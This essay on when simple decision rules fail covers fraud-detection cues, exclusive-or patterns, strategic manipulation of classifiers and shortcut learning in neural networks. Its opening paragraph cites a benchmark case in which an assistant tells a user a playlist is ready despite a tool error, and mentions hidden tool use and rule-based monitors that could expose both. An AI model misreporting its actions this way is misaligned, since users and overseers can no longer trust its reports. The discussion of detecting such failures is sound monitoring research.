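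A rule that doesn't use a learned score might catch some of the failures that nearly every method in MOOD missed. In one of the benchmark's examples, a tool returns an error message when the assistant tries to create a playlist, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Ordinary software could show the user a warning whenever a tool returns an error, without judging the assistant's reply. It could also list every action the assistant takes, which would expose hidden tool use. Someone would have to think of these failures before writing the rules, but wouldn't need any examples of them. Feng and colleagues did not include such rules among their nine methods.

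## When simple rules fail

Simple rules depend heavily on the choice of cues, because they use few of them and have little or no data to correct a mistake. For example, a warning about every failed tool call works only if someone thinks of using tool errors as a cue. Some other limits of simple rules are already familiar. They lose to flexible models when data are plentiful and stable, a linear fit can change even when the underlying curve stays the same, and an alarm based on a single novelty score can flag harmless text in Swahili. The failures below depend on how a rule combines its cues, who can manipulate them and who chose them.

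### The decisive cue changes

Suppose the bank tests three cues on a set of payments, half of them fraudulent. Distance from home correctly classifies 85% of the fraudulent payments and 85% of the legitimate ones. The hour and the amount each correctly classify 70% of both groups. Within each group, the cues' errors are independent. A one-reason rule uses only distance, so it is right 85% of the time.

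A model with the best possible weights makes the same decisions. For independent cues, the best weight is the logarithm of the cue's odds of being right, which is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for distance and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 each for the hour and the amount. Those two weights add up to 1.69, so the hour and the amount together can't outweigh distance.

Tallying goes with the majority. It is right if distance and at least one other cue are right, or if distance is wrong and both other cues are right:

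0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.49 = 0.847.

Now suppose thieves start to order through computers near their victims' homes, while more customers shop on their travels. Distance is then right for only 40% of payments. The table also shows what happens if the hour falls to 40% instead:

| Rule | Before | Distance falls to 40% | Hour falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-reason rule | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
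| Best weights from training | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| Tallying | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.739 |

Distance affects the tally's decision only when the hour and the amount disagree, which happens in 42% of payments, so the tally's accuracy falls by only 0.42 percentage points for each point that distance's accuracy falls. The one-reason rule's lead of 0.3 percentage points disappears once distance's accuracy drops below 84.5%.

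Simple rules can thus differ more from each other than from a fitted model. Tallying isn't always the safer choice, because a one-reason rule is unaffected by changes in the cues it ignores. If one of the three cues falls to 40% accuracy, and each is equally likely to be the one that falls, tallying averages 71% accuracy and the one-reason rule 70%. They differ mainly in the worst case, where tallying is right 66% of the time and the one-reason rule 40%.

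A fitted model doesn't have to be this fragile either, and slight regularisation would be enough here. If the analyst moves all three weights 4% of the way towards their average, the hour and the amount together can outweigh distance, and the model makes the same decisions as the tally.

The bank might notice the change before it knows which payments were fraudulent. Distance and the hour used to point the same way in 64% of payments, but only 46% after the change. The hour and the amount still agree in 58%, which suggests that the problem is with distance. But the bank can make this check only if it keeps recording the cues that its one-reason rule doesn't use.

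### The outcome depends on a combination of cues

Suppose the bank knows which country a payment comes from and which country the customer's phone is in. A thief abroad uses the card while the customer is at home, or a thief at home uses it while the customer is away:

| Card | Phone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Legitimate |
| Abroad | Abroad | Legitimate |
| Abroad | Home | Fraud |
| Home | Abroad | Fraud |

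Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the payment is fraudulent if one of the two is abroad but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, each cue is useless by itself, since half of the payments from abroad are fraudulent and so are half of those from home. Both cues have a validity of 0.5, so Take The Best has no basis for ranking them or for deciding whether abroad or home indicates fraud, and 1R is right half the time.

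A tally that raises an alarm when either the card or the phone is abroad is right for three of the four combinations, but it flags every customer who uses a card on holiday. A fast-and-frugal tree can't do better than this 75%, because it decides half of the payments on its first cue alone and gets half of those wrong. An ordinary decision tree could ask about the phone after either answer about the card, and would then classify every payment correctly. However, many tree-learning programs choose one question at a time by how much it improves the predictions, and neither question improves them on its own.

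The easiest solution is to define a new cue, "card and phone in different countries". With this cue, even 1R is always right. An expert who understands the fraud will think of the comparison immediately, so simple rules can handle combinations that someone already knows about.

Finding unknown combinations in a small sample is much harder. Twenty cues form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Suppose the bank has ten known payments and its cues are pure noise, each present half the time. Any given exclusive-or pattern has a 1 in 512 chance of matching either all ten outcomes or their exact opposites. A search through the groups of three would therefore find, on average, about two patterns that fit perfectly by chance. A sample too small for estimating weights is also too small for this kind of search.

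Pure exclusive-or patterns are probably rare in data collected for prediction, because people tend to record facts that seem informative by themselves. Milder versions do occur, as in the chess endgame on which all of Jung and colleagues' linear models failed.

### No usable cues exist

All the rules so far start from cues such as "at night" or "far from home", but a photograph doesn't come with such cues. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell cars from trucks in small pictures, and it was right 95.4% of the time. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of 1,024 points.

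No expert could say whether a brighter pixel in the third row suggests a truck, so a tally would have no basis for counting it for or against one. 1R would have to rely on a single pixel, which might show the sky instead of the cab if the truck were slightly further to the left. The arrangement of many pixels distinguishes a truck, and that arrangement keeps its meaning when the individual values change.

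Simple rules are sometimes easier to apply to text, where ordinary software can count the cues. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. The cues included the number of links, phone numbers, words and capital letters. But a harmful request in everyday language may have no such cues, and the detector T3 did badly on these requests even with learned embeddings.

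A person can often supply the missing cues, as physicians do when they read an electrocardiogram for the heart-disease tree. Otherwise a learned model has to supply them. If a model trained on millions of pictures can detect cues such as an open cargo bed on a vehicle, an analyst might need only 20 labelled pictures to build a good tree from those cues. But if the model misclassifies cargo beds in snow, the tree's decisive cue has changed, with the same result as in the distance example.

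### An adversary learns the rule

Spammers can change many of the cues in the Apontador reviews. Hardt and colleagues introduce this problem with the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do better in school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

School admission can be modeled as a game with two moves. The school publishes a classifier, and each family then changes its cues if admission is worth more to it than the money or effort the change takes. The school wants its decisions to match what the families were like before they changed anything.

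Suppose admission is worth 2 units to every family, each book costs 0.01 units, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If it publishes a cut-off of 101, a family with no books can reach it for 1.01 units, so everyone gets in. If it publishes a cut-off of 300, a family will buy at most 199 books, so only those who started with more than 100 get in. The school admits the right children again, although many of their parents have to buy books they don't need. This solution also requires books to cost every family the same. A family that pays half as much per book is willing to buy up to 399, so it can reach the cut-off even if it starts with none.

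Hardt and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose every state x has a score g(x), and the cost of moving from x to y is

max{0, g(y) − g(x)}.

The best classifier is then a single cut-off on g, so the school has to learn only where to put the cut-off. But g measures how hard a state is to reach, not how well it predicts. A cue that takes no effort to change gets no weight, however accurate it was in the training data. The result doesn't extend to every cost function. Hardt and colleagues show that for arbitrary distances between states, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable.

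They tested the method on the Apontador reviews with simulated spammers. They assumed that a spammer loses more by removing a link, which may be the whole purpose of the message, than by adding words. Their classifier did better than a standard linear support vector machine with even a small amount of manipulation, and even when the assumed losses were partly wrong. Learning its weights from data didn't protect the support vector machine. However, the simulated spammers behaved roughly as assumed, and real ones might not.

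In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Each classification rule was a weighted sum of only three behaviours. The standard rule for income gave positive weight to outgoing calls and incoming texts and negative weight to outgoing texts. Only some participants saw the rule.

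Although the standard rules used only three cues, they were not robust to disclosure. Across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity, their typical error was $4.00 when they were secret and $4.93 when participants could see them.

The researchers had already measured how far people would change each behaviour for a small payment. They estimated that outgoing calls were about 17 times as costly to change as outgoing texts. They then built rules that took these costs into account. The new rule for income put 73% less weight on outgoing texts. When participants could see the cost-aware rules, the typical error was $4.31. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a later version of the paper, disclosure reduces the performance of standard rules by 17% and of cost-aware rules by 6%.

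Both kinds of rule used up to three behaviours, so the improvement came from choosing and weighting those behaviours better. The experiment is less informative about whether such rules are worth using, because the standard income rule explained under 2% of the variation in income even before anyone tried to manipulate it.

Choosing cues that people understand easily can also conflict with choosing cues that are hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues found that people could change the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length. A designer who insists on cues that anyone can follow may therefore choose those that are easiest to fake.

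An operator could use a complicated classifier and keep it secret. In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy seems to have worked for a while. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could have been due to chance. But *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to manipulate a hidden classifier, and Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. A thief can succeed without understanding the whole classifier by finding one kind of payment that gets through. Lukas suggests that fraudsters could also probe a model, provoke retraining and exploit the transition.

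Regularisation alone doesn't protect a model against manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse regressions fitted to honest data and then applied to people who manipulate their cues. If the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the change in a cue, the resulting bias is proportional to the strength of the ridge penalty.

The way a rule combines its cues also affects how much an adversary has to fake. The checkpoint tree clears any vehicle with more than one occupant, regardless of the other cues. An attacker who knew this would need only a passenger, while a tally might still raise an alarm because of the other cues. A cue is harder to fake when the attack requires the behavior it measures, such as failure to stop, because the adversary has to sacrifice part of the goal to change it.

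Designers may be able to identify such cues without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. As with the checkpoint experts, the respondents' judgements about which cues were better seem more reliable than their numerical estimates.

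### The expert's theory is wrong

Tallying needs only the direction of each cue, but an expert can be wrong about that too. Suppose three independent cues each give the right answer 70% of the time. If the expert has all the directions right, the majority is right in 78% of cases. With one direction wrong, this falls to 62%, which is worse than using either of the two correctly directed cues alone. With two wrong, it is 38%.

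A few labelled cases would usually expose the mistake. A cue that the expert has read backwards is right only 30% of the time, so there is an 85% chance that it will be right in four or fewer of ten cases. But an unseen threat has no labelled cases, so the error can remain until the harm occurs.

Even trained researchers can be wrong about the direction of an effect. According to Hullman and colleagues, experiments in social psychology often test "weak theories", which predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Other researchers could not replicate many of the published conclusions. Hullman and colleagues list small samples, noisy measurements and the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results among the causes. An expert who bases a rule on a dozen remembered cases faces the same problems and has no held-out cases to test it on. Although the rule has no fitted weights,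 the expert may have overfitted when choosing its cues.

A rule can also prevent people from discovering that it is wrong. If judges jail every defendant with a certain characteristic, court records will contain no evidence that any of them would have returned to court if released, no matter how long the rule is in use.

The checkpoint tree would have a similar problem if insurgents started to attack in pairs. It would clear their vehicles at the first question. Soldiers would be slow to learn of the change because there is only about one successful attack a year.

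This weakness of expert rules is not a reason to prefer a learned classifier, which can't learn about the missing threat either. A better response is to produce some evidence before the threat appears. Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the most effective ways to manipulate each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring "white hat" hackers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A bank could pay people to try to get staged thefts past its rules. Any theft that got through would reveal a gap in the rules, but the test would cover only the methods that the testers had thought of.

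Designers can also base their rules on what an attack requires, which is less likely to change than the attackers' habits.

### The learner chooses a shortcut

Neural networks can also end up relying on one simple cue without anyone intending it. For example, if nearly all the swans in its training pictures are white and nearly all the bears are brown or black, a network might learn to tell them apart by colour, in which case it will mistake a polar bear for a swan.

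Shah and colleagues studied this tendency, known as simplicity bias, in artificial data where they could control how complex each cue was. They measured a cue's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that cue alone. A single cut-off on a simple cue separates the two categories, while the categories alternate along the scale of a complex cue, so that low values might mean A, slightly higher ones B, and still higher ones A again.

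In one dataset, each cue alone was enough to classify every case correctly. To find out which cues the networks had learned to use, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some cues across cases, which destroys their relation to the category. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues made no difference, even when there were 249.

The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could recognise most of them.

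The bias toward simple cues can reduce accuracy even when the environment does not change. In another test, the simple cue was right in 95% of cases and each complex cue was right in all of them. The networks still used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex cues and reached 100%.

In effect, these networks had become one-reason rules. Take The Best checks the cue with the highest validity first, but the networks relied on the cue that was easiest to learn. If that cue changes, they fail in the same way as the bank's distance rule. A network with thousands of weights can therefore be as fragile as a rule with one question, and much harder to inspect.

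Most of this evidence comes from data that Shah and colleagues designed to separate simple cues from complex ones. They only conjecture that reliance on simple cues explains failures elsewhere, which requires the misleading cues in real data to be simple too. Some clearly are, such as those Lukas describes in models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which learned to use hospital tags, markers of the patient's position and the word "portable" on the image. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can indicate how staff handled a patient without showing anything about the lungs. It would not help a model at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone.

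Lukas also mentions a model that predicted which psychiatric patients would return to hospital. It had learned from the times at which patients received medication, which were related to nursing shift changes. He blames such shortcuts on models with too much capacity, which can pick up any pattern in the data. But a single printed word is a very simple pattern, and 1R would also use it if that rule made the fewest errors on the training data. Reducing the capacity of the COVID-19 models might have made them rely on the word even more, because signs of lung disease are harder to learn.

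Averaging several networks doesn't necessarily help. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles on their artificial data still ignored every complex cue, because each network had learned to use the same simple one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training the networks one after another, each time removing from the data the main patterns that earlier networks used. *DIVE* (2024) reports that ensembles whose members are designed to differ have had some success. Li and colleagues' generative classifiers, which model the whole image, are another approach.

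A shortcut is easier to spot in a rule that is simple in the strict sense. If 1R produced the rule "portable means COVID-19", any radiologist who read it would reject it. To find the same shortcut in a network, someone has to suspect it and then test for it, for example by covering up the word and checking whether the diagnosis changes.
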